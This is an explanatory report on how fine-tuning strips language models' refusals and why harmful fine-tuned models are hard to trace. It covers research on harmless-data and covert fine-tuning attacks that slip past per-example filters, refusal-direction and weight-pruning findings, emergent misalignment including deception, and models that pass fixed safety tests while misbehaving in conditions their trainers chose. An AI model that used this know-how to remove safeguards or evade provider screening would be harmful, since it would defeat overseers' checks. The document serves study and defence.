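# Misuse of fine-tuned AI models and the difficulty of identifying who trained them

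## What fine-tuning is and who can do it

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Businesses mostly want it for consistency. *Mastering Model Adaptation* (Brown, 2026), a guide from Google's cloud business, mentions companies that need every answer in their house style or in a non-standard data format. A small amount of fine-tuning can also make a model answer harmful requests that it used to decline. Investigators who find such a model often can't determine where it came from or who made it. Their chances depend largely on where the training took place. A company that trains models for customers on its own servers has records of each job, but someone who downloads a model and retrains it at home may leave none.

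### Weights, safety training and refusals

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A modern model has billions of weights, and sometimes more than a trillion. During training, the model processes an enormous quantity of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct next token more probable.

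After pretraining, a model will continue almost any text, whether or not the result is helpful. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own attempts until it behaves like an assistant. Safety training is the part of this work that teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as for help building a weapon. When the model declines a harmful request because of this training, its response is called a refusal.

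A model's refusals depend on the same weights as its grammar and arithmetic, so later training that changes those weights can weaken the refusals too, for reasons the next section explains. Providers therefore add filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and rules about who may hold an account. Together with the refusals, these measures make up a model's safeguards. The provider can apply the added measures only while the model runs on computers it controls. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download, run and retrain the weights. Anyone who downloads such a model gets its refusals but none of the other safeguards.

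### How the training works

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and the answers the model should give. For a prompt x and a desired answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}). This sum measures how improbable the desired answer is under the model, token by token. It reaches zero only if the model is certain to produce exactly that answer.

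Fine-tuning requires modest amounts of data. *Supervised fine-tuning*, a customer guide from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500. The example job in OpenAI's guide processed 1,700 tokens, or a few pages of text, and finished in about 15 minutes.

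Reinforcement fine-tuning works without fixed answers. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, a program or second model that scores each answer. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the platform draws several answers to each prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the guide's worked example, half of the score comes from an exact match on one field and half from another model's rating of a written explanation. A provider checking such a job for harmful intent has to examine the grader as well as the prompts, because the prompts alone don't show which answers the training will reward.

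Both methods can change every weight in the model, but that is expensive, so many services instead train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour when added to it. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where r is called the rank, and training adjusts only r(d + k) numbers instead of d × k. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, while its adapter at rank 32 has 262,144, one sixty-fourth as many.

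The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* puts the resulting adapter files at tens of megabytes and notes that a user can swap one adapter for another without reloading the underlying model. This matters for tracing because the part that makes a model harmful may be a small file that its maker can share separately from the large, ordinary model it modifies.

### Three routes to a fine-tuned model

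A person can fine-tune a model independently or through a hosted service, which trains the model on the customer's data using the provider's computers. Some hosted services fine-tune closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, while others fine-tune open-weight models.

| Route | Who sees the training data | Who holds the result | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service, closed model | The provider | The provider | The provider |
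| Hosted service, open-weight model | The provider, at least while training runs | The provider, and also the customer if the service allows downloads | The provider, but only for copies on its own servers |
| Own machines | The trainer alone | The trainer | The trainer, until copies spread |

A customer who fine-tunes a closed model never gets access to its weights. On Google's service, the customer puts a file of training examples into Google's cloud storage, picks a Gemini model and an adapter size, and starts the job. Google then runs the tuned model at an address on its own system. OpenAI gives the customer a model name to use in requests.

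The provider "sees" the data in the sense that its systems hold the file and could scan it, not that an employee reads it. The provider is not always the company that developed the model. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers models from many developers on a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains* (2025) promises that customers' data never leaves AWS's environment during fine-tuning. If another company developed the model, such a promise would mean that AWS, not the developer, could inspect the customer's training data.

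The provider has almost complete power to withdraw a tuned model, because the tuned version can't run once the provider shuts off the model it is built on. In *Deprecations*, its public timetable of retirements, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but says it may shut them down sooner if safety or compliance requires it.

The best-known service built around open-weight models is Tinker, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* reports that it launched in private beta, with early users at Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The division of labour is unusual. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* documentation explains that the customer writes a short program containing the data and the training objective, which runs on an ordinary computer,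 while the company's processors do the heavy computation. The company can look at the training examples because they have to reach its processors, but the customer controls the form in which they arrive and chooses the objective. Afterwards the customer can download the trained weights and run them anywhere.

Once a customer downloads the weights, the provider loses control of them. It can close the account and delete its own copy, but the customer's copy will still work. After that, the provider can restrict use only by contract. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, last updated in July 2026, covers weights that the company makes available, including modified versions. It forbids users to disable the models' protective measures to produce prohibited content, and it makes them responsible for anyone they let use the model through their own products. These terms are sensible,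 but the company can enforce them only against someone it can identify.

Training on one's own machines involves no provider. The trainer downloads an open-weight model, runs free software on it and keeps the result, and nobody else needs to know that the training happened. A single good graphics card is enough to train an adapter for a small model. For a large model, the trainer would probably rent processors from a cloud company, which would have a billing record but wouldn't ordinarily look at what ran on the machines. Once the trainer has published the weights, nobody can recall them. Stripped models, which are copies deliberately altered to remove their refusals, already circulate this way.

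### What is on offer in December 2026

Closed-model fine-tuning services have shrunk this year, as OpenAI is closing its own in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and on 2 July it stopped accepting them from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. They can keep using models they have already tuned until OpenAI retires the base models.

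OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* pointed out that supervised fine-tuning was already limited to the GPT-4.1 family and reinforcement fine-tuning to o4-mini. The o4-mini shutdown will therefore leave OpenAI's customers with no model for reinforcement fine-tuning. As of July, the timetable had no shutdown date for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini, so harmful models built on those two, if there are any, could outlast the fine-tuning service.

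OpenAI's stated reason for closing self-serve fine-tuning is commercial. In an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), the company explains that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that it is therefore "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". Closing the service removes one way to misuse OpenAI's models, but the quoted passages don't mention misuse, so it would be a guess to say that OpenAI closed it for that reason.

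Google, by contrast, has made more of its faster, cheaper models available for fine-tuning, but not its newest generation. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that supervised fine-tuning became generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash Lite and 3.1 Flash Lite on 19 October 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Reinforcement fine-tuning of 3.5 Flash has been in preview since June. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and mid-November, and by 23 November it had not announced tuning for any of them.

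AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service on which customers could fine-tune Claude, Anthropic's model family. The offer covered one small model, Claude 3 Haiku. Sawers wrote in May 2026 that this option was still available. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* seems to confirm this, since in July it still listed Claude 3 Haiku as the only tunable Claude model, available in one region, us-west-2.

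By AWS's retirement dates, however, new public fine-tuning of Claude ended in March 2026. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that Claude 3 Haiku entered "Legacy" status in that region on 10 March, and AWS accepts no new fine-tuning jobs on Legacy models. No newer Claude model had replaced it on the July list. Customers who had already tuned Claude 3 Haiku could keep using their versions until the model reached its end of life there on 10 September, which may explain the confusion. After that date, requests to the model fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the developer.

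Going by the same dates, customers can no longer start new jobs on any Llama model (Meta's open-weight family) that AWS listed, and the last of these has been closed to new jobs since 30 September. The models remaining from the July list are Amazon's own, chiefly Nova. AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning* lists Nova 2 Lite for that method, with up to 20,000 prompts per customisation, and refers customers to a separate service for some open-weight models.

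Services for open-weight models offer a much wider range of models. Tinker covers models from one billion to more than a trillion parameters (another word for weights), though it trains only adapters. Its makers believe that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning for many important uses. Google also hosts fine-tuning for open-weight models, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists several sizes of Gemma 4, Google's own open-weight family. A customer who wants to fine-tune a very large model today will therefore probably use an open-weight one, and quite possibly be able to download a copy.

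### Three things attribution can mean

Attribution means establishing what or who is responsible for a harmful output. People use the word for identifying the base model, the training job or the person. An investigator may identify one of these and still be far from identifying the others.

Identifying the base model means finding out which developer's model the harmful one started from. This can help the developer study how its safeguards failed or decide whether someone broke its licence. It does little to narrow down the suspects if the base is a popular open-weight model that anyone could have downloaded.

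Identifying the training job means finding the particular run that changed the model, with its data and its date. Hosted services are good at this. The example record in OpenAI's guide contains the base model, a job number, the training file, the start and finish times and an identifier for the customer's organisation. But OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune a model that has already been fine-tuned, so the harmful behaviour may have built up over several runs. It also saves versions from the last few passes through the data, and the customer can use each as a separate model. The record helps only if an investigator can connect the harmful output to a model on that service, and text posted on a web forum doesn't come with a job number. For a model trained at home, there may be no record at all.

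Finding the person is harder still. OpenAI's sample record names an organisation but no individual, and an organisation's account may have many users. Those users may have different permissions. On Microsoft's hosted service, some users can train a model but only those with an owner's role can deploy it, so one employee could make a harmful model and another could release it. The harmful requests may come from someone else, such as a customer of the company that holds the account. In November 2026, Google gave resellers of its models a way to attach an anonymised user ID to each request, so that Google can trace a violation to one end user without penalising the whole account. Google would still have to get the user's name from the reseller.

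None of these findings establishes intent. Some people fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, while others remove them by accident. For example, a company might train a model on ordinary customer-service transcripts and not notice that it now declines fewer harmful requests. Both models could give the same answer to the same dangerous question. The training data is usually the best evidence of intent, and a hosted service may still have it. If someone trained a model privately and then published the weights, an investigator would have to get the data from the trainer, whom they have not yet identified.

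## How further training weakens a model's refusals

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model only to fit the answers in the customer's training file. As described earlier, it reduces the sum of −log p over the tokens of those answers. Suppose a firm uploads a thousand answered questions about tax law. If fitting those answers also makes the model more willing to explain how to poison someone, the sum doesn't rise. The developer taught the model to refuse in an earlier round of training, using a different objective that no longer applies.

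The training objective also determines which tokens change the weights most. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore makes its largest corrections where the desired answer was least likely, which weakens refusals.

### What the experiments found

In October 2023, soon after OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) provided evidence that further training weakens a model's refusals. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, on 330 harmful instructions covering uses that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the share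 of its answers that scored 5 from 1.8% to 88.8%.

Refusals also weakened when the researchers trained both models on a popular public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Adding refusals to the training file helped, as expected from the training objective, but only partly. With 500 such examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers 19.7% of the time, and using 1,000 did not lower the rate further.

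In December 2023, researchers led by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, reported a similar test of GPT-4. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque et al., 2023) found that as few as 15 harmful or 100 harmless examples could remove core safeguards. The 15 harmful examples taught the model to spread misinformation about one public figure, and OpenAI's filter rejected the openly harmful datasets that the team tried. The 100 harmless examples had a much broader effect, raising the share of harmful answers from 0.8% to 71.2%. Yet a different set of 1,000 harmless examples raised it only to 1.3%, so the number of examples does not reliably predict the damage.

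The GPT-4 rates also come from requests worded to encourage an answer. One retrained model gave harmful answers to 80.8% of those requests but to only 3.5% of plain ones, so it could have passed a simple safety test.

Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that fine-tuning could make models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic give detailed, high-quality answers to harmful requests of any kind.

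The problem persists in 2026, at least for small open-weight models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese model of similar size, on harmless examples. They tested the models on the same 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used, and measured general knowledge with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Training on harmless data | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: exam score | Qwen: harmful answers | Qwen: exam score |
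|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| Adapter, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| Adapter, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Training adapters weakened refusals far less than full fine-tuning did. This is mildly good news for honest customers of hosted services, many of which train only adapters. But the protection shrank with more data, and on Llama it was mostly gone by 5,000 examples.

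Other work from this year suggests that results vary considerably between models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, confirmed in their own tests that fine-tuning on harmless samples can weaken refusals, but also found that some direct weight edits that had worked on older models had less effect on modern ones. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that harmless data can weaken audio models too. Fine-tuning on specially selected harmless recordings raised the rate of harmful answers from single digits to as much as 87%.

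### Why refusals are so fragile

Further training can weaken refusals partly because they depend on the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they supplied the opening words of a refusal to the version of Llama 2 without safety training, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as low as 2.1%. That model had learned from ordinary writing that text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

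Safety training can therefore appear to work while changing only the opening of an answer. When the researchers compared the trained and untrained models token by token on harmful answers, the predictions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. The training does little to teach the model to refuse partway through an answer, because people who write example answers don't normally write ones that start to help and then refuse. When the developer instead scores the model's own attempts, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

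Whether a model refuses thus depends largely on a few predictions at the start of its answer, and fine-tuning on harmful examples changes those predictions most. A safety-trained model gives the opening of a helpful reply to a harmful request a very low probability, so that opening adds the most to the training loss and training corrects it the most. In the 2024 experiments, six training steps raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Harmless examples contain no harmful requests, but their answers almost always begin by complying, which may push the model towards the same openings.

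Developers can train a model to keep resisting unsafe content later in an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that suppressed unsafe words between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training. Such refusals should be harder to skip past, but someone can still retrain the weights that produce them.

Refusals also seem to depend on a small part of the model's internal activity. A model processes text in layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and often find that moving in one direction through that space corresponds to a change in one trait of the output. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat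 models. Suppressing it sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and strengthening it made the models refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga.

Later work complicates this picture. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline, some because they were dangerous and others because they were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Many of the sets had clearly different directions, but strengthening any of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more of everything. Suppressing the safety direction was more selective, and the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests.

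The 2024 result doesn't seem to hold on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the best single direction removed only 4% of refusals while leaving the answers coherent. This makes one simple way of disabling refusals less reliable, but fine-tuning may still weaken GPT-OSS's refusals because it can change activity in many directions at once.

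Refusals may also depend on only a few of a model's weights. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) traced refusals in Llama 2 chat models to about 3% of the weights. Removing those weights caused only a mild loss of general ability. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) similarly isolates a small part of the difference between a base model and its chat version that accounts for refusals but not for general ability. Wei and colleagues also tried locking the weights they had identified so that fine-tuning could not change them, but this defence held only against small modifications. They suspect that fine-tuning can build new routes around the locked weights.

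Guo and colleagues argue that safety training mainly connects the model's existing recognition of harmful requests to a refusal at the output, and that fine-tuning disturbs this connection. They tested this by measuring how strongly the model leaned towards refusing or complying at each layer. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Replacing the final layer's activations with those from the original model restored 96.9% of the lean towards refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes earlier work consistent with this account, which found separate internal directions for recognising harm and for refusing.

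They also tested a rival explanation, that a few unusual examples in a harmless dataset conflict directly with the safety training. Training on the examples that conflicted least reduced the damage, but the rate of harmful answers still exceeded 52%. A service that screened out only the unusual examples would therefore still allow much of the damage.

If a model still recognizes harmful requests after further training, a few examples of refusals should be enough to restore its own. In the experiments, ten brought harmful answers back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. A hosted service could make this repair before letting a customer use the model. When someone trains an open-weight model on their own machine, the repair is up to them, and a person who wanted to remove the refusals wouldn't make it. The experiments also cover only two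 families of models with seven or eight billion weights, so this explanation may not hold for the largest models.

### How small the change can be

An adapter lets a person train and store far fewer numbers than the full matrix holds. At rank 16, half the rank in the earlier example, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the original 16,777,216.

The proportion is similar across a whole model. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a rank-256 adapter covering all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B contains about 0.70 billion numbers. The count grows in proportion to the rank, so a rank-16 adapter would contain about 44 million. At two bytes per number, its file would be roughly 88 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) achieved an even larger saving in the paper that introduced LoRA. They adapted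 only some of the matrices in GPT-3, at rank 4, and cut the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Adapters also reduce the hardware needed for training, though by a smaller factor, because the full model still has to run while the adapter learns. Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Thinking Machines estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the model, while adapter training takes only slightly more. Almost anyone with the hardware to run an open-weight model can therefore also retrain it.

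Adapters are small, so they are easy to copy. Hu and colleagues estimate that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes if they shared one base model, compared with 35 terabytes if stored as full copies. An adapter downloaded from a hosted service or trained at home can be shared as easily as a short video.

The maker can also permanently add the adapter's numbers to the original matrices, which produces a model of the normal size with no separate adapter file. An investigator may therefore find the same modification either as a separate file or as part of a full model.

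### Lost refusals, knowledge and ability

Removing a refusal is much easier than teaching a model something new. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief on Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments, reports that the retrained models answered a range of requests, including requests for bomb-making instructions and malware, although the researchers had not trained them on those tasks. Ten short training examples could hardly have contained the knowledge needed to answer, so the models must have acquired it in pretraining, and the refusals had kept users from getting it.

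Adding knowledge takes more data and more room in the weights. Thinking Machines found that adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fall behind once a dataset exceeds what the adapter can hold. A change in behaviour may need very little room. In one of the company's reinforcement learning runs, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems. If each attempt yields one bit of information, the run supplies about 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about three million parameters.

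A model without refusals is roughly as dangerous as its knowledge and skill allow. If the developer left a subject out of pretraining, someone who wants the model's help with it has to find the material and train the model on it. This is why some defences for open-weight models work by removing knowledge.

Whether a retrained model keeps its ability depends on how the training went. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) reports that a version of GPT-4 that gave harmful answers about 95% of the time nearly matched or beat the original on standard benchmarks. Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the general loss as mild, but full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered Llama's exam score by 13.6 points. After 5,000 examples it scored 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so even if it answers a dangerous question, there is little reason to trust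 the answer.

The adapter results are more worrying on this point because Llama became far less likely to refuse while staying about as knowledgeable as before. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, it gave harmful answers 44.8% of the time and had lost only 3.3 points on the exam.

None of these percentages directly measures how much help a criminal would get, because an answer can violate a usage policy and still be wrong about the chemistry. In most of the studies, another AI model judged whether an answer was harmful.

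### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly, for example by being deceptive, on subjects unrelated to the training data. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats it as distinct from the loss of refusals, because a model that has merely stopped refusing still gives harmful answers only when someone asks for them, while an emergently misaligned model may give a bad answer to an innocent question.

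*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the first demonstration, in 2025, in which a model trained to write code with security holes became misaligned across a broad range of subjects. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. The flawed code therefore can't be the whole cause, and what the training examples imply about its purpose seems to matter.

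The effect also occurs in large models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. A small change to the weights can be enough, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that other researchers have produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter.

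One explanation is that the model already contains something like a bad character, learned from the many kinds of people and fiction in its pretraining text, and that narrow training strengthens it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives the most direct support for this idea. It found that four unrelated kinds of bad training data shared a small set of directions already present in the model's activations before fine-tuning. Blocking activity along those directions during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding activity along them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment of up to 45.4%.

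Two other studies fit this account reasonably well. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the internal components most closely linked to misalignment in separately trained models and found that three of the top five recurred every time. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's activations before any narrow training to partly predict which questions would draw bad answers afterward. They also found that some questions were affected much more than others.

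The effect looks real, but a figure such as 40.7% depends partly on how the researchers measured it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier studies had reported that a little good training quickly reverses it, but most of that apparent recovery disappeared once the team controlled for the length of the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the measured rate shifted substantially when a different judge scored the same answers.

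Emergent misalignment makes it harder to tell what a trainer intended. A company might fine-tune a coding assistant on its own old software, unaware that much of it is insecure, and end up with a model that gives dangerous medical advice. Even an investigator who could open the training file on a hosted service would find nothing in it about medicine.

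## How hosted services screen training jobs and how much they catch

A hosted service can spot a harmful training job more easily than an outside investigator can, because it holds the customer's file, the original model and the retrained one. It can check a job before, during and after training, and whenever someone uses the resulting model. OpenAI and Microsoft describe automatic checks before and after training in their customer guides. These checks can stop openly harmful jobs but are much less effective against disguised ones. The best-documented attempt to catch disguised jobs would also flag many innocent customers.

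### Screening the uploaded data

OpenAI automatically screens a training file when the customer starts a job with it, and also screens the separate file of test examples. Large files take longer to screen, and a file for reinforcement fine-tuning can contain up to 50,000 examples. Once a file has passed, the customer can use it in later jobs without waiting again.

*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's rule for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI rejects a file that "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or is meant to produce a model whose outputs would break those policies. The system therefore judges each example separately and counts the violations.

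Microsoft's service automatically checks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training starts. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, the job fails if harmful content exceeds a severity level set by Microsoft. The customer gets a message naming the categories and pays nothing. Customers can't change the severity thresholds, even if they have permission to loosen the filters on their finished models.

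That rule causes trouble for some honest customers. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked for help on Microsoft's support forum after the check rejected her organisation's file for violence, apparently because of 70 lines. The organisation considered those lines essential because it was building a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. A classifier meant to recognise violent text has to learn from examples of it. The organisation already had approval to modify the content filters on deployed models, but that approval didn't cover training.

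A content filter measures how harmful a text looks, but the provider needs to know what the text will teach the model. A news report about a murder may look worse than a polite exchange that teaches a model to obey anyone. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports that OpenAI's moderation tool, a general filter for harmful text, flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer, a public dataset that many developers use to make models more helpful. One flagged passage merely discussed why people fear death. When the researchers added a small share of examples designed to weaken refusals, the tool flagged none of them.

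### Changing the training

A provider can also alter the training so that bad examples do less damage. The simplest method is to mix in safety examples, which are harmful requests paired with refusals. The algorithm then minimises

L_customer + λ L_safety

where L_customer is the usual loss on the customer's answers, L_safety measures how improbable the refusals have become and λ sets how much they count. Weakening the refusals now raises the total. As the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed, this helps only partly.

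Raising λ protects the refusals better but makes it harder for the model to learn what the customer is paying for. *Antibody* (2026) treats this trade-off as the provider's central problem. It reduces the influence of harmful examples on the weight updates, so the provider doesn't have to find and delete them first. It also allows for customers who include harmful data by accident.

The provider has to set up such a defence without knowing which customers need it. In *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026), the provider holds 5,000 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and 5,000 harmless requests with helpful answers. It doesn't know whether a customer's file contains harmful requests, and any in the file are of a different kind from its own. This setup seems realistic, because a provider can write refusals only for the dangers it has thought of and has to hope they carry over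 to others.

Other defences work on particular parts of the model. *SLDR* (2026) scales up the weights of each layer in turn to find which layers most affect refusals, then uses the provider's stored refusals to restore the model's safety. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that some rival defences fail as early as the fifth pass over the training data, while its own held for 50 passes. This is a useful test because a defence isn't worth much if a customer can defeat it by training longer.

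A major limitation of these results is that *Antibody*, *Jailbreak to Protect* and *Safety Anchor* all model the customer's file as a mixture of ordinary and openly harmful examples, the kind of file a data filter is most likely to reject anyway. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning and found that a defence built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. How well a defence worked also depended on the model's design and on how much safety training it had already had.

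Neither OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning nor Microsoft's page mentions any change to the training itself, so it is hard to tell whether commercial services use these methods. They would be awkward to use in a service like Tinker, because customers write their own training objective. The company could still train the model on safety examples after the customer's training finished, but a customer who downloaded the weights could then undo the effect with further training.

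### Testing the finished model

After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, including hate, sexual content, self-harm, illicit instructions, propaganda, sensitive data and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. Each category has its own pass mark, and OpenAI blocks deployment if too many of the model's answers fail in any category. The customer can look up which categories the model failed, and the guide suggests using the results to choose additional training data.

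Microsoft tests the finished model the same way it tests its base models. It simulates a conversation with the model and measures how often the model produces harmful content in the same four categories as before. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the model and doesn't pay for the training. In Microsoft's more general safety testing, described in its *safety evaluations transparency note*, one version of GPT-4o attacks the customer's application to draw out bad answers, and another labels each answer's risk from very low to high.

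Microsoft evaluates the fine-tuned model in a private workspace for that customer, doesn't store training data in connection with the evaluation, and logs only whether the model was deployable. This protects confidentiality, but if the model later proves harmful, an investigator would learn from the log only that it had passed.

The tests also pass some harmful models and fail some harmless ones. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer described a version of GPT-4.1 mini that turned questions about data into plans for analysing them. It failed OpenAI's safety test, so the customer retrained with the same settings on an older dataset that had produced a passing model, but the new model failed too. A reply in the thread reported that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this happening again, which suggests that the test was at fault.

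The opposite mistake, passing a harmful model, is more dangerous. A fixed test shows only how a model answers the test's questions, and a model may behave well on those but badly in circumstances its trainer knows about. One of the retrained GPT-4 models described earlier did this. Egler and colleagues found the same problem with several published attacks. The retrained models looked fairly safe on a standard benchmark but much less safe when the researchers questioned them in ways suited to each attack.

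### Monitoring use and the limit of judging examples separately

Even if a model passes every earlier check, the service may still filter its requests and answers. This monitoring has an advantage over the other checks because a person who wants harmful answers must eventually ask for them, but it doesn't help once a customer has downloaded the weights.

Davies and colleagues built a monitor from o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and tested it on two older covert attacks. Together, the monitor and the model's own refusals blocked between 13% and 33% of harmful requests when the monitor looked only for policy violations, and between 66% and 77% when it also flagged exchanges that seemed strange. A provider that blocked exchanges just for seeming strange would presumably also stop some customers with unusual but legitimate work.

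Davies and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, concluded that checking each training example or conversation separately is fundamentally limited, because individually harmless examples can together produce a harmful model.

A stricter filter doesn't solve this. A filter of this kind scores each example xᵢ as f(xᵢ) = 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and rejects the file if the sum of the scores exceeds some limit. If every example scores 0, the sum is 0 and the file passes however low the limit is, whatever the examples would teach together. Making f stricter would catch such a file only by flagging examples that are harmless in themselves, and honest customers use those examples too.

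A defender therefore has to look across training examples for patterns that no single example contains. It also has to look across jobs, since a customer may train one model in several rounds that each look harmless, and across accounts, since one person may hold several or work with others.

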